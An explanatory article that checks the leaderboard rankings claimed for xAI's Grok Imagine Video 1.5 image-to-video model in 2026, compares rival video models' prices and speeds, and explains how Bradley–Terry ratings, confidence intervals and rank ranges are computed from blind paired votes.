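# Grok Imagine Video 1.5 on the video-generation leaderboards

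## The model and the rankings claimed for it in June 2026

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 is an AI model that turns a still image into a short video with sound. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened it to developers as a preview on 3 June 2026 and released it generally on 16 June. Around the release, posts on X and articles in the technology press placed the model at or near the top of several public leaderboards for AI video. On 1 December, Arena (2026), which runs one of those leaderboards, listed it eleventh.

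Leaderboards from different months list the maker of Grok Imagine Video 1.5 as either xAI or SpaceXAI. Older listings and most of the June coverage use xAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a July story about the language model Grok 4.5, calls Musk's company SpaceXAI, and Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* uses the same name for the maker of grok-imagine-video-1.5 in August.

### Image-to-video, text-to-video and the blind paired vote

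In image-to-video generation, the user supplies a still image, usually with a text prompt that describes the motion, and the model produces a clip that continues from that image. In text-to-video generation, the user supplies only the prompt, and the model generates the look of the scene as well as its movement.

The sample code in xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026) illustrates the first task. A developer sends a picture of a helmet and asks for a slow camera push-in while embers drift across a battlefield and the wind stirs the helmet's crest. The developer also sets the length to ten seconds and the resolution to 720p (frames 720 pixels high). Lighting and detail should carry over from the picture, and the prompt can direct the camera, pacing and sound.

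Leaderboards rank text-to-video and image-to-video separately, and the June claims all concern image-to-video. The preview in xAI's developer interface did not accept a text prompt alone, according to Build Fast with AI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Review 2026* (2026), although xAI's consumer site did. Arena did not add a version of 1.5 to its text-to-video board until 5 September, when it listed one as grok-imagine-video-1.5-agent, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

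The rankings rest on blind paired votes, in which a person watches two videos that different models made from the same input and picks the better one without knowing which models made them. On Arena's website, the voter types a prompt, or uploads an image and adds a prompt, then gets two videos from anonymous models and clicks to choose one. Design Arena's *Methodology* explains that hiding the names keeps a voter's opinion of a brand from affecting the choice. A vote records which video the person preferred but not the reason, which could be the motion, the sound or a character's face. From many such votes, a site computes a rating for each model that is meaningful only relative to the other ratings on the same board.

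Three organisations publish the rankings that matter here:

- Arena, formerly LMArena, is a public voting site at arena.ai. Its board for this task is the Image-to-Video Arena.
- Design Arena is a separate public voting site for AI-made designs, images and video. Arcada Labs runs it, and Design Arena puts its voters in more than 190 countries.
- Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking company. It ranks video models by the blind votes of evaluators whom it has screened, as the notes to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, its current image-to-video board with sound, explain.

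The leaderboards' names are easy to confuse. Arena and Artificial Analysis each have a Video Arena, and Design Arena has an image-to-video category. An article that credits "the Image-to-Video Arena" or "the Video Arena" may mean any of the three, and several articles in June attributed one site's number to another.

### From the first model to the general release

xAI came late to video. It bought a video-generation startup, Hotshot, in March 2025, according to KOCPC's *xAI Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Tops Global Rankings* (2026), and had no video product of its own until later that year. Its first Grok Imagine video model reached the leaderboards on 28 January 2026, the date of the launch announcement, xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026). On the same day Arena put a 480p version on both its text-to-video and its image-to-video boards, and a 720p version followed on the image-to-video board on 4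 February.

Artificial Analysis put that first model at the top of both its text-to-video and image-to-video rankings at launch, ahead of models from Google, Runway and Kling, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Arena (2026) ranked an xAI model first on its image-to-video board on 6 March, with a rating of 1404±6, two points above one of Google's. So part of the news about version 1.5 was that xAI had returned to first place.

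The 1.5 preview appeared on 30 or 31 May. Build Fast with AI gives both days for the debut and notes that the model's identifier carries the date 30 May. Arena announced the ranking on X on 31 May, according to TraeAI's *Grok-Imagine-Video-1.5-Preview*, a tracking page on a Chinese AI news site. Arena's changelog has no entry for the preview, so the date it joined the leaderboard comes from the post and outside reports. Arena published the result three days before xAI opened the preview to developers, and the votes behind it must have been cast earlier still.

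On 3 June xAI made the preview available through its API, which lets developers call the model from their own software. The Decoder's *xAI updates Grok Imagine to 1.5* covered the API release without mentioning any leaderboard. It named ByteDance's Seedance and Google's Veo as the direct competitors and added that OpenAI had recently withdrawn its video model, Sora. According to Build Fast with AI, xAI added 1.5 to its release notes on 11 June.

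General release came on 16 June, and it split the model in two. Developers got grok-imagine-video-1.5 through the API. Users of the Grok website and the phone apps got a separate version, Video 1.5 Fast. In xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), the announcement of that day, the company listed its improvements over the previous model:

- **Sound.** The model generates effects, background noise and dialogue in the same pass as the picture, so that sounds fall on the action that causes them. xAI also described speech as clearer and better matched to the video.
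- **Motion.** Movement holds together over the length of a clip, with fewer warped shapes and more believable weight and momentum.
- **Speed.** The Fast version makes a six-second 720p video in about 25 seconds, where the previous model needed more than 40.

xAI had already described the January model as generating sound together with the picture, so the June claim is that the sound is better. Build Fast with AI gives a maximum clip length of 15 seconds, up from 10. The resolution stayed at 720p, which WinBuzzer's *AI Video* considered the main obstacle to professional use, since several rivals already offered 1080p.

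xAI cited no ranking in either June announcement. There is no leaderboard, rating or rival model on the page of 3 June, and the page of 16 June compares 1.5 only with its predecessor. This was a change of habit. In January the company had put the rankings near the top of its launch page, with a table of Artificial Analysis's text-to-video standings that had Grok Imagine first, Veo 3.1 Fast fourth and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro ninth. Charts below it plotted scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena against price and waiting time. xAI even reported a paired comparison of its own for video editing, in which human raters preferred Grok Imagine to Kling o1 57% of the time and to Runway Aleph 64.1% of the time. Anyone who wants the source of the June rankings has to look elsewhere.

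### Who claimed what

Arena made the first claim in a post on X. TraeAI's *Grok-Imagine-Video-1.5-Preview (720p) has landed #1* preserves the text. Arena reported a gain of 52 points over the 720p version of the previous model and said that the preview had passed "the best video models Seedance-2.0 and HappyHorse", which are from ByteDance and Alibaba respectively. It also congratulated xAI and Musk. TraeAI complained in its summary that the post gave no technical details and did not explain the method.

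A week later, on 8 June, the @grok account, which belongs to xAI's chatbot, announced that the preview led the image-to-video category on a different site, Design Arena, with a rating of 1,357. The announcement also advertised an average generation time of 41.2 seconds. Blockchain.News' *Grok Imagine Video tops Design Arena* (2026) reported the announcement the same day and gave the margin as 49 points over Seedance 2.0 and its faster variant.

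The claims then spread through the press. Build Fast with AI published a long review on 17 June. Zhang (2026) reported the general release and a ranking the same day in *xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Sets Benchmark in AI Video*, and WinBuzzer followed on 18 June. The claims and their figures are as follows.

| Date (2026) | Who made the claim | Board as named | Place | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
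| 31 May | Arena, on X (text at TraeAI) | Image-to-Video Arena | First | 52 points above the previous model |
| 5 June | KOCPC | Artificial Analysis Video Arena | First | 1404±6 |
| 8 June | @grok, on X (reported by Blockchain.News) | Design Arena | First | 1,357 |
| 17 June | Build Fast with AI | Image-to-Video Arena | First | 1,473 |
| 17 June | Zhang | "Image-to-Video Arena", operator not given | First | 1,330 |
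| 18 June | WinBuzzer | "Image-to-Video Arena", operator not given | "Near the top" | About 1,330 |

The 1,473 rating comes from Arena, but the text of Arena's post gave only the 52-point gain. Write-ups such as Build Fast with AI's reported the rating itself. A directory entry, aibestat's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, adds that it was based on more than 5,500 votes. The gain implies that the older 720p model was rated 1,421 at the time.

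Arena measured the 52-point Elo gain against xAI's previous model. Build Fast with AI reported this correctly at the start of its review, but a few paragraphs later described a "+52 Elo advantage" over Seedance 2.0. Arena's post gave no margin over Seedance. The Design Arena announcement did give a 49-point lead over Seedance, but Design Arena is a different site with different voters. The two numbers are close enough to be easily confused.

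KOCPC reported that Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis, with a rating of 1404±6 and an improvement of 52 points, but none of this came from Artificial Analysis. The improvement comes from Arena's post of 31 May. The rating and its margin of error are those of an xAI model on Arena's board of 6 March, almost three months before 1.5 appeared.

The source of "about 1,330" is less clear. Neither Zhang nor WinBuzzer named the company behind the board, and the number matches neither Arena's 1,473 nor Design Arena's 1,357. Magic Hour's *Image to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026), a table that combines the three sites, listed the first Grok Imagine video model at 1,333 on Artificial Analysis and 1,328 on Design Arena on 6 April. The figure may have come from an out-of-date table showing one of those ratings, but this is a guess from the numbers alone. Zhang also wrote that the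 model had beaten Veo, Sora and Seedance in blind evaluations. On Arena, at least, Sora 2 was on a different board. The changelog records it joining the text-to-video board in October 2025 and has no entry for it under image-to-video.

None of the six claims puts version 1.5 second. The closest is WinBuzzer's "near the top", which doesn't give a specific rank. Magic Hour's table of 6 April does place an xAI model second, with a score of 98.9 to Seedance 2.0's 100, but that model was version 1.5's predecessor, and Magic Hour calculated the score itself by combining rankings from three other sites.

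Arena and the @grok account both named the preview version in their posts on X, which appeared before 16 June, and Arena specified 720p. Build Fast with AI also attributed its figure of 1,473 to the preview. Zhang and WinBuzzer gave their rankings in articles about the general release. By then, the version most people could open on their phones was Video 1.5 Fast, which neither X post mentioned.

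## The rival models from Google, OpenAI, ByteDance and others

Arena announced on 31 May that the 1.5 preview had taken first place, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse, which were both new that spring. Google's Veo 3.1 was the established competitor. By 1 December, ten models ranked above version 1.5 on Arena's image-to-video board, and seven of them had come out after June.

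### Who the rivals were

The release months below come mostly from Artificial Analysis, and the dates in the fourth column come from Arena's changelog. The changelog has gaps, so a dash in that column does not mean that Arena left the model out. The leaderboards test the models at the resolutions listed, but makers may offer higher ones. "Yes" under sound means that Artificial Analysis ranks the model on its board with audio, except for Sora 2, where the information comes from OpenAI.

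| Maker | Model | Released | Joined Arena's image-to-video board | Resolution tested | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sora 2 | September 2025 | No entry (text-to-video only) | – | Yes |
| Google | Veo 3.1 | January 2026 | 20 October 2025 | Up to 1080p | Yes |
| Kuaishou | Kling 3.0 | February 2026 | 26 February 2026 | 720p and 1080p | Yes |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 | March 2026 | – | 720p | Yes |
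| Alibaba | HappyHorse 1.0 | April 2026 | – | – | Yes |
| Alibaba | Wan 2.7 | April 2026 | 23 June 2026 | – | Yes |
| Google | Gemini Omni Flash | May 2026 | – | – | Yes |
| Alibaba | HappyHorse 1.1 | June 2026 | – | – | Yes |
| MiniMax | H3 | July 2026 | 3 August 2026 | 768p | Yes |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | 17 August 2026 | 720p | Yes |
| Google | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | August 2026 | 27 August 2026 | – | Yes |
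| Alibaba | Wan 3.0 | August 2026 | 2 September 2026 | – | Yes |
| Kuaishou | Kling 4.0 | November 2026 | – | – | – |
| Google | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | By 1 December 2026 | – | – | – |

Google had two lines of video models, Veo and Gemini Omni. The table dates Veo 3.1 to January, but that is probably the date of an update, because Arena already had versions of it in October 2025. Gemini Omni Flash dates from May, the same month as the 1.5 preview. Arena first listed it on 11 June, on the text-to-video board, after both Arena and the @grok account had announced first places for xAI.

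The June coverage mentioned Seedance 2.0 more than any other rival. ByteDance launched it in China early in 2026 and then added it to CapCut, its video-editing app, as *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes. It makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p and generates stereo sound together with the picture. Users can supply up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, whereas Grok Imagine Video 1.5 starts from a single image. Seedance can also cut between several camera shots within one clip. In CapCut, ByteDance blocks starting images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters.

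Alibaba has two video model families, HappyHorse and Wan, which Artificial Analysis lists under different parts of the company. HappyHorse 1.0 reached the public leaderboards in early April, while still in closed beta, and took first place in several categories within weeks. Like xAI's preview that year, it led a leaderboard before most people could use it.

Kling is made by Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. WinBuzzer named Kling 2.6 as an alternative to version 1.5 in June, but Kuaishou had by then offered Kling 3.0 for about four months. The only date for Kling 4.0 is the one in its name on Arena's board, kling-4.0-20261103. MiniMax, also a Chinese company, released H3 with open weights, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own hardware. No other model in the table is labeled open-weights on the leaderboards.

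Smaller developers also have rival models. Skywork AI released SkyReels V4 in March, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 and HiDream-O1-Video came out in the second half of the year. Of the models above version 1.5 on Arena's December board, only SkyReels V4, Seedance 2.0 and the first Gemini Omni Flash were already out when xAI made its general release.

### Whether version 1.5 beat Sora

Zhang wrote in an article of 17 June that version 1.5 had beaten Veo, Sora and Seedance in blind evaluations. Readers can check the claim for Veo and Seedance, which were on the image-to-video boards, but Sora is much harder to find there.

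OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with synchronised dialogue and sound effects, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). On 24 March 2026 the company said it would shut down the Sora app, website and API. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision partly to the amount of computing power Sora used when all the leading AI companies were short of it. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* adds that daily users had fallen from about a million to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run. The day after the announcement, Musk wrote that xAI was "doubling down" on video and that the next Grok Imagine release would be "epic", in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI 'Doubling Down' on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026).

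The shutdown does not settle the matter, because OpenAI shut Sora down in stages. The app and website closed on 26 April, but OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API. Leaderboard operators could therefore still have requested new Sora videos when version 1.5 came out. The lists of models on each site's image-to-video board are more useful evidence.

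OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) reproduces Arena's full boards from February. Three Sora models are on the text-to-video board, but none is among the 33 models on the image-to-video board. Arena's changelog records no later addition. The changelog has gaps, but they matter little here because Magic Hour's combined table of 6 April also has no Arena image-to-video rating for Sora, and Arena's page of 1 December names 41 of 51 models, none of which is a Sora model.

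Magic Hour's April table has no Artificial Analysis image-to-video rating for Sora. Sora is also not in any of the 31 places on Artificial Analysis's August leaderboard with audio.

Magic Hour's April table lists Sora 2 eighth and Sora 2 Pro ninth on Design Arena's image-to-video board, which xAI's first video model led. Design Arena is therefore the only one of the three sites where voters might have compared Sora with version 1.5, but it is unknown whether Sora was still on the board in June. Blockchain.News's 8 June report mentions only Seedance 2.0 and Seedance 2.0 Fast as ranking behind version 1.5.

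No known image-to-video leaderboard lists both Sora and version 1.5. The two could not be compared on text-to-video through the API in June, because version 1.5 needed a starting image there. The agent version on Arena's text-to-video board appeared far too late to support an article from that month.

The claim fits the previous model. Gaga, which sells its own video generator, reported in a blog post, *Grok Imagine Outperforms Sora and Veo*, that version 1.0 had come first on Design Arena in text-to-video, image-to-video and video editing, ahead of Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Sora 2 Pro. Magic Hour's table shows the same result for image-to-video. Zhang's rating of 1,330 may also date from version 1.0, so the article may have taken both the rating and the claimed win from the older model's results. But version 1.0 did not lead on every site, and in February Sora 2 Pro was two places above it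 on Arena's text-to-video leaderboard.

Sora may return. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI had a plan to bring it back.

### What the models cost

Reports on Grok Imagine often describe it as a top-ranked model at a low price. They usually give the price as $4.20 a minute, which was accurate for version 1.0. When that version launched, *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* compared its price with $12 a minute for Google's Veo 3.1 Preview and $30 for Sora 2 Pro, all with sound. Gaga's post used the same three figures.

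At the same resolution, version 1.5 costs twice as much per second of finished video as version 1.0, according to xAI's *grok-imagine-video*, the price page for version 1.0, and its page for version 1.5.

| Price per minute of video | 480p | 720p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | $3.00 | $4.20 | No price listed |
| Version 1.5 | $4.80 | $8.40 | $15.00 |

With version 1.5, xAI charges an additional $0.01 for the starting image, up from $0.002. The Design Arena announcement of 8 June advertised $0.08 a second, which is the 480p rate and the first listed on xAI's price page. The version Arena ranked makes 720p video, which costs $0.14 a second.

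Artificial Analysis listed version 1.5 at $8.40 a minute in August and $15.00 in October, but xAI had not raised its prices. As the second table shows, the August figure is the 720p price and the October figure is the 1080p price. On 10 June, The Context's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Shows the Real Pricing Shape of API Video* (2026) gave the same 480p and 720p rates as today and listed no higher resolution, so xAI must have added 1080p between then and October. Artificial Analysis says in a note to its boards that its prices are for a minute of 1080p video, so it presumably switched once there was a 1080p price.

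Several rivals' listings changed over the same months. The next table shows the two sets of prices from Artificial Analysis alongside the median cost per video that Arena published on 1 December.

| Model | Artificial Analysis, August (per minute) | Artificial Analysis, October (per minute) | Arena, December (per video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video 1.0 | $4.20 | – | $0.56 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | $8.40 | $15.00 | $1.12 |
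| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | $24.00 | – |
| Gemini Omni Flash | $6.00 | – | $1.00 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | – | $9.12 | $1.00 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | – | – | $0.70 |
| Seedance 2.0 | $9.07 | $22.45 | $1.51 |
| Seedance 2.5 | – | $34.12 | $2.31 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | $13.20 | $14.40 | $1.40 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | $9.90 | $10.80 | – |
| Wan 2.7 | $9.00 | – | $0.80 |
| Wan 3.0 | – | $12.00 | $2.00 |
| Kling 3.0 (1080p) | $20.16 | $10.08 | – |
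| Kling 4.0 | – | – | $1.54 |
| MiniMax H3 | $7.80 | $4.80 | $1.30 |

In August, version 1.5 cost about a third as much as Veo 3.1 and slightly less than Seedance 2.0. Gemini Omni Flash and MiniMax H3 were cheaper still, and both ranked above it. The October prices are harder to compare because they seem to be for different resolutions. Seedance 2.0's listed price more than doubled when Artificial Analysis dropped "720p" from the model's name, so it probably went through the same change of resolution as Grok. Other models kept lower resolutions in their names, including H3 at 768p and FLUX 3 Max at 720p, so their prices are almost certainly not for 1080p video. FLUX 3 Max cost $2.55 a minute, less than a third of what xAI charges for 720p.

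These are also the makers' own prices, and resellers can charge much more. Higgsfield, one reseller, sold Seedance 2.0 for $0.30 a second in the spring, or $18 a minute, about twice the August price in the table.

Arena ranks version 1.5 at 720p, and its listed cost of $1.12 per video is exactly the price of eight seconds at that resolution, so the figure doesn't mix resolutions. Version 1.5 is the eighth cheapest of the top fifteen models on the December board. But clips from different models probably differ in length. At August's prices, the $1.51 listed for Seedance 2.0 and the $1.00 for the first Gemini Omni Flash would each buy ten seconds. If those are the real lengths, Seedance costs 35% more than version 1.5 per video but about 8% more per second, and Gemini Omni Flash is about a tenth cheaper per video but nearly 30% cheaper per second.

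Arena also plots score against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both. In December, version 1.5 was not on the frontier because Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash scored higher and cost $0.42 less per video. Version 1.0 was on it because it was the cheapest of the top fifteen models.

Design Arena's June announcement used the same idea as a selling point. Blockchain.News reported that the preview had set new frontiers for both price and speed. This added little to the claim of first place, because the model with the highest rating on a board is always on the frontier, however slow or expensive it is.

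### How fast they are

The two generation times that circulated in June are for different products. xAI reported 25 seconds for six-second clips from Video 1.5 Fast. Design Arena reported an average of 41.2 seconds for the preview, and the announcement didn't give the length or resolution of the clips.

Reported times can depend more on the method of measurement than on the model. For version 1.0, xAI gave a time of more than 40 seconds, Magic Hour's April table lists 23.1 seconds, and Artificial Analysis measured an average of 110.1 seconds at launch. Magic Hour describes its figure as the approximate time to the first image, which may explain why it is so low.

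Speed comparisons within one source are safer, but the available ones cover version 1.0. In Magic Hour's table, version 1.0 was faster than Seedance 2.0 (35 seconds), Veo 3.1 (48.9), Sora 2 (87) and the 1080p version of Kling 3.0 (218). In Artificial Analysis's launch measurements, it was much faster than Sora 2 Pro (448.4 seconds) but slower than Kling 2.5 Turbo (89.2) and Vidu Q2 (39.1). For version 1.5, xAI compared only the Fast version with its predecessor. The API version, which developers pay for, has no comparable figure.

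## How paired votes become a rating and a rank

Arena and Artificial Analysis both turn paired votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, according to Arena's *FAQ* and Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2024). It also underlies chess Elo ratings, so leaderboards often call their numbers Elo scores.

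### From a rating gap to a win rate

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single strength, its rating R. The chance that model i beats model j in one vote is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

The formula uses only the gap between the two ratings. A model 400 points ahead should win ten votes for every one it loses. The 400 is a convention of the Elo scale, and a different number would stretch or shrink the ratings without changing any prediction.

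For June, aibestat lists Arena ratings of 1,473 for the preview of Grok Imagine Video 1.5 and 1,467 for Seedance 2.0. The table converts this 6-point gap and some others into win rates.

| Gap in points | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model | Example on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50.9% | The 1.5 preview over Seedance 2.0, June |
| 52 | 57.4% | The 1.5 preview over xAI's previous model, June |
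| 57 | 58.1% | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash over version 1.5, December |
| 100 | 64.0% | – |
| 400 | 90.9% | – |

Based on their ratings, the preview would win about 509 of 1,000 votes against Seedance 2.0. This is an estimate from the ratings, not a count of the votes in which the two models met.

The site calculates the ratings by working backward from the votes. With any set of ratings, the formula gives a probability for each recorded vote, and multiplying those probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record. The site chooses the ratings that make this likelihood as large as possible. With those ratings, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This calculation is a logistic regression, which standard software solves quickly even for millions of votes.

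### An example with three models

Suppose voters compare models A and B 100 times and choose A 60 times. They also compare B and C 100 times and choose B 60 times, but they never compare A and C. Winning 60% of votes means odds of 1.5 to 1. The rating gap is 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points, so A is 70 points above B, and B is 70 points above C. With B set at 1000, the ratings are 1070, 1000 and 930. The 140-point gap between A and C implies that A would win 69% of votes against C.

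Now voters compare A and C 100 times, and A wins only 60. No set of ratings can reproduce all three results, because a model that beats B 60% of the time should beat the weaker C more often than that. The fit instead matches each model's total wins. From 200 votes each, A has 120 wins, B has 100 and C has 80, which gives ratings of about 1047, 1000 and 953.

| Pair | Wins recorded for the first model | Predicted by the old ratings | Predicted by the new ratings |
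|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 of 100 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| B against C | 60 of 100 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| A against C | 60 of 100 | 69.2 | 63.3 |

The full set of 300 votes is about three and a half times as likely under the new ratings as under the old ones. A's lead over B has shrunk from 70 points to 47, even though there were no new votes between them. Published ratings shift for the same reason. Judging by the 52-point gain, xAI's previous model was rated 1,421 on Arena in June. It was rated 1,410 on Arena's board of 1 December.

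### How this differs from chess-style Elo

Chess federations update a player's rating after each game. The new rating is the old one plus K × (S − E), where S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), E is the win probability from the formula above, and K controls how much one game can change the rating. Beating a stronger opponent earns more points than beating a weaker one because E is lower.

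The drawback is that the ratings depend on the order of the votes. If models A and B both start at 1000, with K at 32, and A wins the first vote and B the second, B ends about three points ahead. If B wins first and A second, A ends ahead, although each model still has one win. Jiang, Ku and colleagues, who describe a voting site for image and video models in *GenAI Arena* (2024), considered this acceptable for human competitors, who usually play fewer than 100 games a year. They chose a joint Bradley–Terry fit for their site because AI models collect thousands of votes of uncertain quality.

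Updating a score after each game has the advantage that the score can follow a competitor whose performance changes, because it never settles on a final value, as Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. A joint fit settles on the true strength if there is one, but it does not adapt. If a company silently replaced the video model behind an existing name, a joint fit would average the old and new versions until the site discarded the earlier votes.

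### Ties

The basic formula doesn't account for ties. The usual workaround, which Jiang and colleagues adopt, counts half of the ties between two models as wins for each, which pulls their ratings closer together. If A wins 40 votes, B wins 20 and 40 are ties, splitting the ties gives A 60% of the votes and a lead of 70 points. Discarding them would give A two thirds of the votes and a lead of 120 points.

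Older extensions of the model treat a tie as a separate outcome. In one from 1967, a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive between two competitors is below a threshold, which is estimated when the model is fitted. Ameli and colleagues tried this and a similar method on votes from Chatbot Arena, the language-model site that became Arena, and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Their own version, which lets the threshold vary from pair to pair, reduced the error about a hundredfold and also improved the predictions of wins and losses.

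Ties do not arise in Artificial Analysis's votes, because its evaluators must pick one of the two videos.

### Anchors, and why boards do not share a scale

Adding 500 points to every model on a board would leave the gaps between ratings, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Because the votes determine only these gaps, the site has to fix a reference point. Artificial Analysis sets the 1080p version of Kling 3.0 at 1,000, so a model rated 1,100 should win 64% of votes against it. Some statisticians instead set the average of all the ratings to zero.

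A rating is meaningful only on its own board because it measures distance from an anchor that each board chooses. In August, Artificial Analysis listed grok-imagine-video-1.5 at 1,111 on its board with audio, 362 points below Arena's June figure for the preview. The gap comes from the different anchors and does not mean the model became worse.

Comparing rating gaps instead of raw ratings removes the effect of each board's anchor, but the boards still differ in their voters, prompts and video settings. Seedance 2.0 was 80 points ahead of version 1.5 on Artificial Analysis in August, which implies that it would win 61% of votes between the two. On Arena in December it was 26 points ahead, which implies 54%. Each win rate describes preferences only under that board's conditions. Artificial Analysis keeps separate ratings for its own boards with and without sound. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a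 weekly report on Arena's rankings from a Chinese technology site, warns against comparing scores across Arena's boards and advises treating gaps within the margin of error as ties.

### Whether a six-point lead settles first place

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so sites publish a confidence interval with it. Arena shows the interval as a ± value after the score. If the assumptions behind the fit hold, 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the model's true rating.

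The June write-ups gave no interval for the preview, but one can be estimated from its vote count. When a model wins about half of n votes, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.25/n). For 5,500 votes that is 0.67 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or ±1.3 percentage points. Near an even split, each percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so the interval is about ±9 rating points.

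That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the opponents' ratings as known exactly and every pairing as evenly matched. On Arena's December 2025 board, an Alibaba model with 5,806 votes had an interval of ±12. Vote counts are also not a reliable guide to the published interval. On the March 2026 board, a Kling model with 4,111 votes had ±11, and a Google model with 51,820 votes had ±10.

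Even at ±9, the preview's 6-point lead over Seedance 2.0 is too small to establish which model is stronger. If Seedance's rating was equally uncertain, the lead was 6 ± 13 points, so the true gap could have been anything from 19 points in the preview's favour to 7 against it. If Seedance's rating had no error, the lead was still 6 ± 9. With no other information, the chance that the preview was the stronger model on Arena's votes is roughly 80% in the first case and 90% in the second. That is a reasonable basis for listing it first, but not for saying that it had beaten Seedance. The 52-point gain over xAI's previous model is much larger than any of these margins.

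In direct contests, separating an expected win rate of 50.9% from 50% would take about 13,000 votes between the two models, enough to bring the margin of error below 0.86 percentage points. Even then, a true six-point rating lead would go undetected about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 26,000 votes. A 52-point lead could be detected about half the time with about 175 votes. Arena's fit also uses votes against other models, so it does not depend on direct contests alone, but the preview's 5,500 votes were its total against all opponents.

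A lead this small also depends on very few votes. By the same approximation, removing about 95 of the preview's wins would erase it. Arena's board had about 521,000 votes in March and 2.7 million in December, so 95 votes were between 0.004% and 0.02% of the total in June. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports a similar result for Chatbot Arena, where removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top language model. The paper's method searches for the most damaging votes to remove, so losing the same number at random would not necessarily have this effect. The percentage is also so small partly because it is a share of all votes on the site, and few of those involve the top two models.

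### Rank ranges

Sites turn the intervals into a range of possible ranks for each model. Arena described its current rule in a post on 14 November 2025. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is higher than the model's own lower limit. Models whose ranges overlap count as tied, although the main rank column still gives each a different rank.

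On the March board, for example, the xAI model in first place had a rating of 1404±6, so its lower limit was 1398. Two Google models had upper limits above that, at 1414 and 1406, and the next model's upper limit was 1396. The xAI model's rank range was therefore first to third.

If the preview's interval in June was at least ±9, its lower limit was 1,464 or less, which is below Seedance 2.0's rating of 1,467. Under Arena's rule, both models could then have ranked first, however precise Seedance's rating was.

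The rule is cautious. If two models have intervals of ±9 and ratings 14 points apart, their intervals overlap, but the gap between them is 14 ± 13, which just excludes zero. Artificial Analysis instead calculates the ranges on its overall boards by simulating the full leaderboard. It uses the simpler method, based on each model's own interval, only for category boards and filtered views. Its intervals now also include the uncertainty in every other model's rating.

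### What the model assumes

All these intervals cover only sampling error, and they hold only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes reasonably well. By Arena's December board, version 1.5 had gone from six points ahead of Seedance 2.0 in June to 26 behind. Sampling error in the June votes can't easily explain that 32-point swing, even with intervals of ±12 for both models. The voters, the prompts or the models themselves may have changed, and the June rating was for the preview.

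One assumption is that votes are independent. They may not be if one person casts many votes or many votes concern the same prompt, and Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its intervals may be slightly too narrow for this reason. For example, if 5,500 votes came in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry as much information as about 2,900 independent votes, and the interval would grow from ±9 to about ±13.

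The rating model also gives each competitor a single strength across all prompts. Suppose a video model wins 70% of votes on portraits and 40% on landscapes. If half the prompts are portraits and half are landscapes, it wins 55% overall and rates 35 points above its rival. If only a quarter are portraits, it wins 47.5% and rates 17 points below. Both ratings are correct for their mix of prompts. Artificial Analysis samples its prompts evenly across uses and abilities and publishes separate rankings by category. A site can also add terms to the fit for influences other than strength. In May 2026 Arena did this on its text, vision, search and document boards, to correct for an answer's position on the screen and for the company behind the earlier turns of a conversation. It did not list the video boards among those changed.

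The third assumption rules out cycles. If A wins at least half its votes against B, and B at least half against C, then the Bradley–Terry model requires A to do at least as well against C as the better of those two results. Real preferences can break this rule. Voters might prefer A to B for its motion, B to C for its sound and C to A for its faces. If each preference wins 60 votes out of 100, all three models finish with 100 wins from 200 votes, and the fit gives them the same rating. The fit then predicts an even split in every pairing, although the actual split is 60–40, and the leaderboard would not show the error. The more elaborate models of Ameli and colleagues, which allow for correlations between competitors, do not solve the problem, because they still place every competitor on a single scale of strength.

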